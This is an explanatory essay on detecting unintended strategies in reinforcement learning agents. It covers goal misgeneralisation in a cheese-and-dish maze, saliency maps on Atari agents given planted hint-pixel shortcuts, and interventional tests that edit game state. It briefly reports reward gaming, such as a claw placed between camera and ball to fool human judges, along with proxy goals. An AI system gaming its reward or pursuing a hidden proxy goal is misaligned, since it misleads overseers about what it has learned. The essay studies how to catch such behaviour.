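# Looking inside reinforcement learning policies for unintended strategies

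## Why an agent's strategy can be hidden, and what inspection would have to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to train agents for Atari games, chess and Minecraft, and to adjust large language models. They choose the reward, but the agent's behaviour comes from a neural network whose many adjustable numbers nobody set by hand. Two agents can earn the same reward for quite different reasons.

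Interpretability research examines the network itself to find out what it computes. It could be used to catch an unwanted strategy in a reinforcement learning agent while the agent still behaves well. Whether it can do that has to be tested, and the answer depends on distinctions that are easy to blur.

### A mouse, some cheese and a dish

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) presents a small game in which a mouse moves through a maze containing a piece of cheese and a dish. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and no other reward. A program generates the mazes, or levels, so the mouse cannot succeed by memorising one route.

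The mouse observes the maze as a stack of 15-by-15 grids of zeros and ones that encode the layout and the objects. Its policy is the learned function that maps this observation to a probability for each action. The network gives each action a raw score, called a logit. Each logit is then exponentiated and divided by the sum of the exponentials to give a probability. With four possible moves and logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the mouse makes the first move about 71% of the time and each of the others just under 10%.

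The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between the observation and the logits. The early layers are convolutional. They apply the same small filter at every position, so their activations form grids that keep the layout of the maze. Each grid is called a channel. One channel might have high values at dead ends and another around the cheese. Nobody assigns these roles, so finding out what a channel responds to takes research.

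Many agents have a second output, the value function or critic, which estimates the future reward from the current situation. Later rewards count for less:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cheese ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and makes that action more or less likely next time accordingly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents whose policy and critic share their convolutional layers, so one channel can feed both.

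### Two goals that training cannot separate

An unintended strategy is any way of earning reward that the designers did not want. Sometimes the reward is at fault. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that was supposed to grasp a ball with a claw and was rewarded by human judges. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. Better judging would have removed that problem. The mouse's case is harder because its reward is exactly right.

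Suppose that in every training level the cheese lies on the dish. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" then prescribe the same path. A mouse with either goal takes the same steps and collects the same reward at the same moment, and the training algorithm has nothing else to go on. Going to the dish is a proxy goal: it coincides with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the condition precisely. A level $\theta$ fails to distinguish the two goals if every policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

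$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\text{proxy}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\text{true}}(\pi;\theta)$$

In such a level, pursuing the proxy perfectly never costs the agent any reward, so training never pushes against it.

A few training levels that separate the cheese from the dish may not be enough to teach the mouse to seek the cheese. If a share $\alpha$ of the levels separate them, and the total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1, a mouse that always heads for the dish scores at most $\alpha$ below the best possible policy on average. Real training stops short of the best possible policy, and if the shortfall is at least $\alpha$, training may produce the dish-seeking mouse. In experiments with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the mouse learned to reach the cheese when about 1% of the levels separated it from the dish. A variant in which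 the proxy was the corner of the maze needed about 10%.

If the reward does not distinguish between the goals, the biases of the network and the training algorithm determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler to learn than the intended goal, or that come up more often. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where the red line was in the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. It usually chose the object that matched in colour over the one that matched in shape, although the training reward did not favour either feature.

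The overlap does not have to be perfect. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

### Competence at the wrong thing

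Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. When an agent is out of distribution, in situations unlike those in its training, it earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They call the reward it was trained on the intended objective, and the reward its behaviour fits the behavioural objective. In their best-known example, an agent trained to collect a coin ran past it.

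A mouse that bumps into walls when the mazes change also earns little reward, but only because it is incompetent. The difference matters because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent one can use everything it has learned to reach the wrong outcome. Unlike the trick with the claw, which earned a high score from a faulty reward, goal misgeneralisation leads to a low score even though the reward is sound.

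Langosco and colleagues measure whether an agent acts "capably" by comparing two explanations of the path it took. The first is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the second is that it was a mere device, choosing each move from a fixed table according to the kind of square in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low but the observed paths are more probable, on average, under the first explanation than under the second.

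They tried this on paths they generated themselves in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. It gave 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The authors concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

This definition is of limited use as a warning because it needs paths from the new environment, where the agent is already failing. One way around this is to train on levels that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find them by searching for levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralisation. In their experiments, it helped a good deal but still failed in some cases where separating levels were very rare. The method also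 assumes that designers can produce such levels before deployment and that the reward is reliable in them.

Anyone who suspects that the dish influences the mouse can test this by moving the dish and watching what the mouse does. Looking inside the network is mainly worthwhile when nobody has thought of the dish, or when nobody can set up the situation that would expose the problem.

### The tools

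A saliency map is a heat map of how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output. A common method is to take the gradient of the output, such as the critic's value, with respect to each pixel. This measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Attribution divides the output into contributions from parts of the input or from internal features such as channels. Integrated gradients, for instance, changes the input gradually from a blank baseline to the actual input and adds up each part's effect on the output along the way.

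A linear probe is a simple model that researchers train separately to predict a concept from the network's activations. A concept here is a human-defined property of the situation, such as "the cheese is to the left of the mouse". The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself from whatever information the activations contained.

Activation patching runs the network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those it computed on a second input. If the mouse now moves as it would have on the second input, the replaced activations carry the information that changed its movement.

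A steering vector is the difference between two sets of activations, for example from the same maze with and without the cheese. Researchers add it to the network's activations, or subtract it, while the agent plays, and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Observing and intervening

Researchers can use saliency maps, attribution and probes to study a network without changing it, or use patching and steering to change it and record the effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also distinguishes between observational and interventional methods. It classifies probing as observational because a probe shows how a network encodes information but not how the network uses it.

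*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three whole numbers and is small enough to check by hand. One neuron in its middle layer holds the sum of the first two numbers, a second holds the sum of all three, and a third holds the last number. The output copies the second neuron and gives the other two a weight of zero. On the input 1, 2, 3, the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

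A probe on the first neuron recovers the sum of the first two numbers without error, but patching shows that the network does not compute its answer by adding the third number to this neuron's value. The neuron holds 9 on the input 4, 5, 6 and 3 on the input 1, 2, 3. When the 9 replaces the 3 while the network processes 1, 2, 3, the network still answers 6, whereas it would answer 9 + 3 = 12 if it added the third number to the neuron's value.

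The same difficulty applies to the mouse. The dish is part of its observation, so a probe could probably find the dish's position in the early channels of any mouse, including one that heads only for cheese. And as long as the cheese always lies on the dish in training, the two share a position in every training level, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Inspection that relies on training levels alone therefore can't show which of the two the mouse is pursuing.

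Probes sometimes find information that a network uses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers edited those activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, which showed that the network used the information the probes had found.

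Attribution falls between the two groups. Geiger and colleagues accept that it measures something causal, since it tracks how the output responds to each part, but they object that one number per part is too little information. If a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 using two neurons, one for each pair, both neurons receive an attribution of 7, which doesn't show that they add different pairs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many gradient-based methods only approximate the effect of a real change, sometimes badly. They cite tests in which some of these methods gave attributions that did not depend on the model at all. An attribution heat map can therefore be a reason to run an intervention, but it is a poor substitute for running one.

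Interventions have weaknesses of their own. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the input could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a network matter. A large enough edit can also push the network into a state it never reaches by itself, and the odd behaviour that follows may reveal little about how the network normally works. Controls help here. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one from earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, who deleted a property from a network's activations and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

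### When inspection can claim to have come first

A well-controlled intervention shows that the network uses some feature, but not that anyone could have foreseen a failure. Sharkey and colleagues regret that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they propose testing whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about what the network will do. To pass this test, the claim that inspection revealed a proxy goal before behaviour did must meet three conditions.

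1. Investigators made the finding before anyone had seen the failure.
2. The finding predicted what the agent would do in new situations.
3. Someone then put the agent in those situations, and the prediction came true.

In the mouse example, suppose investigators had seen only levels with the cheese on the dish. They would first have to find, for example, a channel in the network that tracks the dish and drives the logits. They would then write down a prediction that the mouse will go to an empty dish and leave the cheese. After that, they would test the prediction by running the mouse on levels where the cheese and the dish are apart.

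The first condition guards against hindsight. Someone who has watched the mouse sit on an empty dish knows what to look for, and in a network with hundreds of channels will very likely find something that fits. The finding can still be a good explanation of the failure and may help with a repair, but it comes too late to be a warning. This condition is also the hardest for probes to meet because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined and labelled. Someone would have to suspect that the dish matters before building a probe for it, and moving the dish would then be an easier test. Methods that start from the network's own channels, without a list of concepts, have a better chance of finding a strategy that nobody suspected.

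The second and third conditions exclude findings that are true but predict nothing specific, such as "the network represents the dish." A prediction such as "the mouse will choose the dish over the cheese" can turn out false. Researchers also have to count failed predictions, because a team that made twenty and reported only the one that succeeded would seem to have foresight. Researchers who plant a flaw in an agent already know what it is, so their experiments meet the first condition only if the people inspecting the network do not.

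## Atari agents given a planted shortcut: what saliency maps caught

Researchers have long used Atari games to test reinforcement learning agents that see only the pixels on the screen. Such agents have beaten human scores in many of the games, often without anyone knowing how they play. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) used saliency maps to study how agents play, and in particular to look for agents that earned high rewards for the wrong reasons. They planted a shortcut in some agents and checked whether the maps exposed it. They also used the maps to explain how ordinary agents played, but the evidence for those explanations is much weaker.

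The agents received one 80-by-80 greyscale image of the game at each step. Four convolutional layers processed the image and fed a memory layer, which also held information from earlier frames. The network computed both the policy's logits and the critic's value from the memory layer.

### Blurring the screen patch by patch

The method blurs a small region of the screen and measures how much the network's outputs change. If $I_t$ is the current frame and $(i,j)$ is a pixel in it, the altered frame is

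$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

Here $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades in a bell shape with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the resulting frame is blurry around $(i,j)$ and sharp everywhere else. If the ball in Pong is there, the blur gives the network less information about its exact position.

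The score for the policy is half the squared length of the change in the logits:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, $I_{1:t}$ for all the frames up to the current one, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with only the latest one blurred. The value function has a separate score, half the squared change in the critic's estimate. Greydanus and colleagues computed both scores at every fifth pixel across and down, using 256 blurs per frame. They enlarged the two grids of scores and laid them over the game, with the policy in blue and the value function in red. The two colours often marked quite different parts of the screen.

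Earlier work on such agents had mostly used gradients, which take less computation, but Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to read. They argue that a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning, such as a scatter of slightly brighter pixels that no real game would produce. Covering a region with a grey square is a more tangible change, but it adds edges and a colour that a network may react to. They blur the region instead, which removes detail and adds little. Their score approximates the gradient only in the direction of the blur, and they hypothesise that this restriction makes the maps clearer.

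The case against gradient maps is based on how the pictures look, but clearer maps are not necessarily more accurate. In the notebook that Greydanus (2017) published for the Breakout comparison, each map has a brightness factor set by hand. For policy and value respectively, the factors are 1 and 15 in the gradient maps and 200 and 100 in the blur maps. A region's brightness therefore can't be compared across maps.

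### What the score leaves out

Suppose a Pong agent can move its paddle up, keep it still or move it down, and its logits for these actions in one frame are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Blurring a patch of the frame changes them to 1.0, 1.0 and −0.5. These changes are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 in size. Their squares add up to 1.5, and half of that is 0.75. The table compares this result with those for two other changes that a blur might cause.

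| Logits (up, still, down) | Score | Probabilities (up, still, down) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 (no blur) | – | 78.6%, 17.5%, 3.9% |
| 1.0, 1.0, −0.5 | 0.75 | 45.0%, 45.0%, 10.0% |
| 3.0, 0.0, −1.5 | 0.75 | 94.3%, 4.7%, 1.0% |
| 3.0, 1.5, 0.0 | 1.5 | 78.6%, 17.5%, 3.9% |

The first blur makes the agent much less likely to move up, and the second makes it almost certain to. Both get the same score, because squaring removes the direction of the change. In the last row, every logit rises by 1. This leaves the policy unchanged, since only differences between logits affect the probabilities, but the patch would appear twice as bright as the other two. Greydanus and colleagues could have avoided this by scoring the probabilities, but they used logits because the maps came out sharper.

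The score also adds up changes over all the actions, including those the agent never considered taking. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) illustrate this problem in *Explain Your Move* with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps a rook and a queen with its bishop. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the evaluation of every move, so this kind of score marks it as important to the bishop's move.

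Puri and colleagues also gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players. The players solved 56.67% of them without a saliency map and 40.84% with maps that used Greydanus and colleagues' scoring method, so on these figures those maps made players less accurate. With Puri and colleagues' own maps, which favour changes specific to the chosen move, they solved 72.41%. These numbers need some caution because, for a third kind of map, the paper's text reports a slight benefit over no map, while its table gives a success rate of only 24.60%.

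Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a more basic fault when they replaced the learned weights in an agent's output layer with random numbers. Those weights turn the network's computations into a choice of action, so a map that explains the choice should change drastically. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' score changed comparatively little. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the learned weights. Huber and colleagues suspect that the original formula registers a general disturbance in the output layer. Their agents were trained with a different method, in which the outputs estimate the future reward of each action, so the result may not carry over exactly.

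They also tested whether the pixels a map ranked highest influenced the agent. They started from a ruined image and restored those pixels first. Maps made with blurring did well when the starting image was random noise and poorly when it was black.

A better saliency formula would still give only a location and an amount. The ball could be bright whether the agent tries to hit it or avoid it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) mentions Pong agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles, although the agents use the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. A region the network uses can also be dark, because if another region carries the same information, the network can use that one when the first is blurred. A single blur would cover both the mouse's cheese and the dish beneath it, so the map would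 show them as one bright spot.

### An answer key at the top of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency method by giving agents a shortcut. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and lit one of them to mark the action that a strong expert agent ranked highest.

They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions. The "overfit" agents saw the true hints and could succeed by copying them. The control agents saw hint pixels with random values, so they had to work out the right action from the ball, the paddle and the rest of the game. Training stopped after 3 million frames, by which time all the agents matched or exceeded human scores. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

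In all three games, the saliency maps differed clearly between the overfit and control agents, and highlighted the hint pixels for the overfit agents. The distinction wasn't perfect, because in some frames of Breakout the overfit agent's map also highlighted the ball.

Inspection succeeded here. The two agents looked the same from the outside, but the saliency maps showed which one depended on hints that would not exist in a normal game. However, the experimenters knew where the hints were, so they knew which part of the map to check. The hints also occupied a strip of the screen where nothing else happened, so any brightness there was suspicious. For a Pong agent that relied on its opponent's habits, the map would highlight the paddles and the ball, just as it might for a good player. Greydanus and colleagues called the example "contrived" in an earlier workshop version of the paper.

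The agents learned their shortcut through supervised imitation, not from reward. Every training frame came with the correct answer, and the hint revealed that answer. A reinforcement learning agent has to discover from occasional points which parts of the screen are useful, so it might pick up the hint more slowly or not at all. The experiment therefore does not show how often reward produces shortcuts like this one. It is still evidence about whether a saliency map can find such a shortcut once a network has learned it, because the blur used to make the map works the same way however the network was trained.

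An easy behavioural test could also have exposed the overfit agents. If they copy the hint pixels, as the saliency map suggests, scrambling those pixels during play should ruin their performance but not a control agent's. Greydanus and colleagues do not report running this test.

### Showing the maps to students

Saliency maps can help people supervise agents only if people draw the right conclusions from them. Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of two agents playing Breakout, one overfit and one control, and said which had the more robust strategy. Then they watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

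| Which agent is more robust? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

In a group of 31, that is a rise from 11 correct answers to 18. Students who changed their minds generally explained that the first agent was mostly watching "the green dots". When asked what information the overfit agent mainly used, about two thirds named the ball before seeing the maps, and about two thirds named the hint pixels afterwards. But 13 of the 31 still did not pick the control agent, even though the overfit agent's map highlighted a row of dots that isn't part of Breakout.

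The design makes it hard to credit the whole improvement to the maps. Every student saw the plain videos first and the maps second, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice. Some students might have changed their answers on a second viewing anyway, and others may have guessed that the new colours were meant to change their minds. The study used one game and one agent of each kind, so it can't show that students would do as well with a less obvious shortcut. The students also had to choose between two agents, whereas someone checking a real system usually has only one, with no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

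A later study from the same university, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), had a stronger design. It split 124 people with no training in AI into four groups and showed them an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps. Another saw bars that split the agent's expected future score into types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants then described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded their descriptions.

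People who saw saliency maps, with or without the bars, did somewhat better than people who didn't, but the evidence was weak. If the maps made no difference, almost 9% of such studies would still show a gap at least this large (p = 0.0858). The group that saw both maps and bars clearly outscored the group that saw neither.

That agent also had a flaw that nobody had planted. Its value estimates included heavy penalties for harming friendly units, even for many actions that attacked only enemies. Eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Saliency maps helped people notice something else. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. Because saliency maps show where an agent is sensitive, they may be the wrong tool for finding out what penalties it predicts.

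### Strategies that nobody planted

Greydanus and colleagues also applied their maps to agents that had learned from the game's own reward over 40 million frames. For the agents that played well, they made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and noted whatever stood out. This is a reasonable way to come up with ideas, but it doesn't involve counting how often a pattern occurred or changing the game to test whether an idea was right.

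In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind it and scores quickly, bouncing between the bricks and the ceiling. Researchers already knew about this strategy from watching agents play. Greydanus and colleagues expected the site of the future tunnel to be bright on the saliency maps from early in the game, but it lit up suddenly. In their example, the critic's map showed little activity, then 20 frames later it was bright at the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

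xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for a software library, reran the analysis on the same trained Breakout agent and also found that holes in the wall strongly affected the value estimate. This confirms the calculation more than the interpretation. A hole in the wall is a good reason to expect more reward, whether the agent aimed for the hole or the ball got there by luck. The policy's own map mainly showed the ball and the paddle. The policy and the critic do share most of their network, so the critic's sudden interest in one spot may well reflect a change in how the agent plays. Showing that would take an intervention, such as filling in the half-dug tunnel and seeing whether the agent's shots change.

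The maps of the Space Invaders agent come closer to predicting its behavior. The researchers could not tell from its play alone whether the agent aimed at individual aliens or sprayed shots at dense groups. In the saliency video, the policy's map highlighted a particular alien before the agent shot at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien just before the reward arrived. Greydanus and colleagues illustrate this with selected frames and do not report how often a highlighted alien was the next one hit, which they could have counted from their recordings.

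Ms. Pac-Man differed because the agent played badly. In the game, the player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. The saliency maps of several partly trained agents showed little response to the ghosts or the character. The maps were bright along the corridors, which change appearance as the dots disappear, and Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agents used the emptied corridors to track their own position. This led them to examine the reward, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost earned zero points rather than a penalty. They suggest that the agents had too little information to learn that ghosts are bad.

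Here a saliency map helped the researchers find a plausible fault in the reward, the lack of a penalty for being caught by a ghost. By then, the failure was already visible, because the agents kept running into ghosts. The diagnosis remains untested. An agent that is caught loses points indirectly, because a game that ends early leaves dots uneaten, so the missing penalty may not be the whole explanation. The obvious check would have been to add a penalty and retrain the agents, but the paper reports no such experiment. Its explanations for two other weak agents are also untested. In the racing game Enduro, for instance, the map was bright on the distant mountains and dark on a car that the agent should have avoided.

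The most ambitious claim concerns Pong. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. The researchers first thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top, but they changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. While the ball was approaching, the policy's map was bright around the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, even at the ball. After the shot, it was bright only around the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that reliably beat this opponent, whose movements follow a fixed rule, and that watching the agent play could not have revealed this.

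If they were right, inspection had revealed a strong agent's brittle strategy before the agent ever lost, which is close to what people looking for hidden strategies hope to find. But the ball could be dark on the map for another reason. The method blurs only the latest frame, and the memory layer still holds what the network computed from the earlier, sharp ones. An agent that tracks the ball's position and speed in its memory might lose very little when one frame is blurred. An agent that plays back a memorised routine would also lose very little, and the map would look the same for both. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the role of memory by shrinking the values in the memory layer by 1%. The Pong agent's policy reacted most just before the ball reached the paddle, but they concede that it might react most to any disturbance at that moment.

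The game itself may also have been too unpredictable for the explanation to hold. Greydanus's notebook loads the v0 version of Breakout. According to Gymnasium, a software library that supplies these games, v0 versions skip a random number of frames and repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. If the Pong agent was trained on the v0 version of Pong, which the paper does not specify, a fixed series of actions would often have failed. The agent could still have exploited the opponent's rule for following the ball, but it would have needed to keep adjusting its actions.

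Greydanus and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the saliency map did not highlight the ball "probably because" the movements of the ball and opponent were predictable. The 2018 paper drops the "probably" but reports no new test to justify the added certainty.

The kill shot is visible just from watching the agent play. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes one in a Pong agent trained with a different algorithm. That agent aimed at the upper or lower part of the screen, where the built-in opponent could not reach the ball, and the paper treats this as a sign that it had learned the opponent's weaknesses. Saliency maps added an account of how the 2018 agent made its kill shot. Testing that account requires altering the opponent or the ball and watching what the agent does. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) took this approach to claims drawn from saliency maps.

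## Testing saliency maps by changing the game

A saliency map shows which parts of the screen an agent is sensitive to, but viewers have to infer what the agent does with that information. Atrey and colleagues wanted to know how often researchers had checked these inferences, so they reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of the papers used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total.

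### Forty-six claims and three experiments

In all 46 claims, researchers assumed that a bright area showed what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also included an explanation, for instance that the agent had recognised an object and was reacting to it. Only three of the 46 came with an experiment. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, four of them about Pong, and ran no experiment on any of the eight.

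Some of the explanations are too vague to test. In the submarine game Seaquest, Zahavy and colleagues (2016) wrote that their agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how anyone could disprove that. In Enduro, an agent's saliency map stopped highlighting the other cars near the end of a stage and highlighted the counter of cars left to pass. Yang and colleagues (2018) wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance", which is their interpretation of a shift that may well have happened.

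The three claims with experiments are more encouraging. Two come from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), whose visualisations suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions. They placed an extra pellet beside a route the agent had taken in training, and the agent went past it and carried on as before. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which helped it clear a triangular formation of aliens. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the aliens. In both games, the agent failed in the way that inspecting it had suggested.

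In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) generated screens that a Seaquest agent rated highly for each action. Many showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, even for actions other than surfacing. They inferred that the agent had not learned to come up for air. They then ran the agent and found that it died mainly of suffocation, which anyone watching it play could also have noticed.

### Editing the game instead of the picture

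To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form:

*{a set of concepts} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}.*

For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and aims shots at it. Stated this way, the claim implies that the agent should also respond to a tunnel in a new place.

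Blurring pixels can't test this claim. An Atari game keeps a hidden record of its state, such as the position of the ball, the bricks still standing and the score. The game draws each frame from that record, and the network receives only the frame. A blur alters the frame after the game has drawn it. The result is a picture that no state of the game would produce, and the network's response to it may reveal little about ordinary play. Editing the record and letting the game draw the frame avoids this problem. It also lets researchers add or remove the tunnel itself, which is what the claim is about.

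Atrey and colleagues call a change to the pixels alone a distortion. They contrast it with edits to the game state that leave the concept in question intact, such as mirroring a wall with a tunnel in it, since the mirrored wall still has a tunnel. They call an edit that changes too much at once a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving the player across the board to test one thing also changes its distance from every enemy, so nobody can tell which change the agent reacted to.

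They ran their tests in ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, for 40 million steps each. They then made three kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and object maps, made by painting over one whole object at a time in the background colour. They formed their hypotheses by watching the agents play with the maps overlaid and noting whatever looked striking.

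### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues slid the wall of bricks sideways with its tunnel intact. An agent that recognised tunnels should have been about equally sensitive to the tunnel wherever it was. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer on the saliency map when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the brightness still did not follow the tunnel. The brightness also did not return when they reflected the ball, paddle and bricks together, which kept every object in the same position relative to the others.

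This counts strongly against the claim that the agent had a general habit of looking for tunnels. The map may still have been accurate, since the network may have responded strongly to a gap in one part of the wall and weakly to the same gap elsewhere. In that case, the explanation was too broad. An agent that usually digs in the same place only needs to learn what the screen looks like when that spot is open, not what a tunnel is. Such a narrow habit would itself be an unintended strategy, one that moving the wall exposed.

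The test is also incomplete, because the claim draws a conclusion about the agent's behaviour but the evidence from the altered games covers only the brightness of the saliency map. Atrey and colleagues do not report where the agent sent the ball after they moved the wall. If the agent had kept shooting through the tunnel in its new position, that would have been good evidence of aiming, whatever the map looked like.

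### A score that the agent was reading

In the Amidar agent's saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, and it stayed bright throughout the game. A person playing Amidar doesn't need the score to choose which way to turn. But the game is so predictable that an agent could choose its next move based on how many points it has. Atrey and colleagues hypothesized that the agent uses the score as a guide to the board and so follows similar paths in every game.

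They tested it by changing the displayed number in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number between 1 and 200 at similar intervals;
- freezing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

They ran 50 games for each of the four changes and followed the first 1,000 steps. All four reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because the agent died early. Yet the brightness of the score on the object maps changed over time in almost the same way as in an undisturbed game.

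To measure the mismatch, they calculated how much reward and saliency differed from the undisturbed game at each step, then correlated the two differences. If saliency tracked how much the score was helping the agent, the two should have moved together. For the object maps, the correlations were 0.274 with the resets, 0.142 with random numbers, 0.041 with the frozen score and 0.119 with the countdown. Even at the highest correlation, changes in saliency account for only about 7.5% of the variation in reward. For the blur maps, all four correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02.

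The text of the paper describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table shows three as significant and only the one for the frozen score as insignificant. This discrepancy hardly affects the argument, because a correlation can be statistically significant and still be weak. Successive steps of a game also resemble one another, so the usual significance test overstates the evidence. And when an agent died, Atrey and colleagues froze its reward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which could create some correlation by itself.

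The saliency maps were more useful here than the paper's conclusion suggests. They highlighted the score, a cue that nobody had planted and that a person would not expect to matter, but that did matter. Watching the agent play would probably not have led anyone to tamper with the score. The warning was incomplete, though, because the maps could not distinguish an agent that uses the score to look up its route from one that merely predicts more reward when the score is high, and they did not change when the agent's play got much worse.

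The experiment does not establish how the agent used the score either. Strange digits might simply have disrupted the network. A useful control would have been to make similar changes to a part of the screen that the maps left dark.

### Enemies near and far

Atrey and colleagues also noticed that enemies in Amidar seemed to brighten on the saliency maps as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its saliency. Then they moved the enemies closer or farther away and measured saliency again.

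The researchers report no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness in the object maps. In the blur maps, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer during ordinary play, with modest but real correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. This pattern largely vanished when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. One enemy kept a weak correlation of −0.126, and the results for the other four were indistinguishable from chance. Something else that happens when enemies are near must have been brightening the map, perhaps the part of the maze where they tend to meet the player.

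So even a viewer who had counted carefully in unaltered games would have reached the wrong conclusion, and only moving the enemies exposed the error. The agent may still avoid enemies, since a memorised route could keep it clear of them in such a predictable game.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. They tested one training method on two games and chose hypotheses that stood out, so the results don't indicate how many of the other 43 claims would fail. Their method also suits agents without memory. An agent that carries information over from earlier frames, as Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent did, would be affected by earlier edits as well as the current one.

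### Better maps

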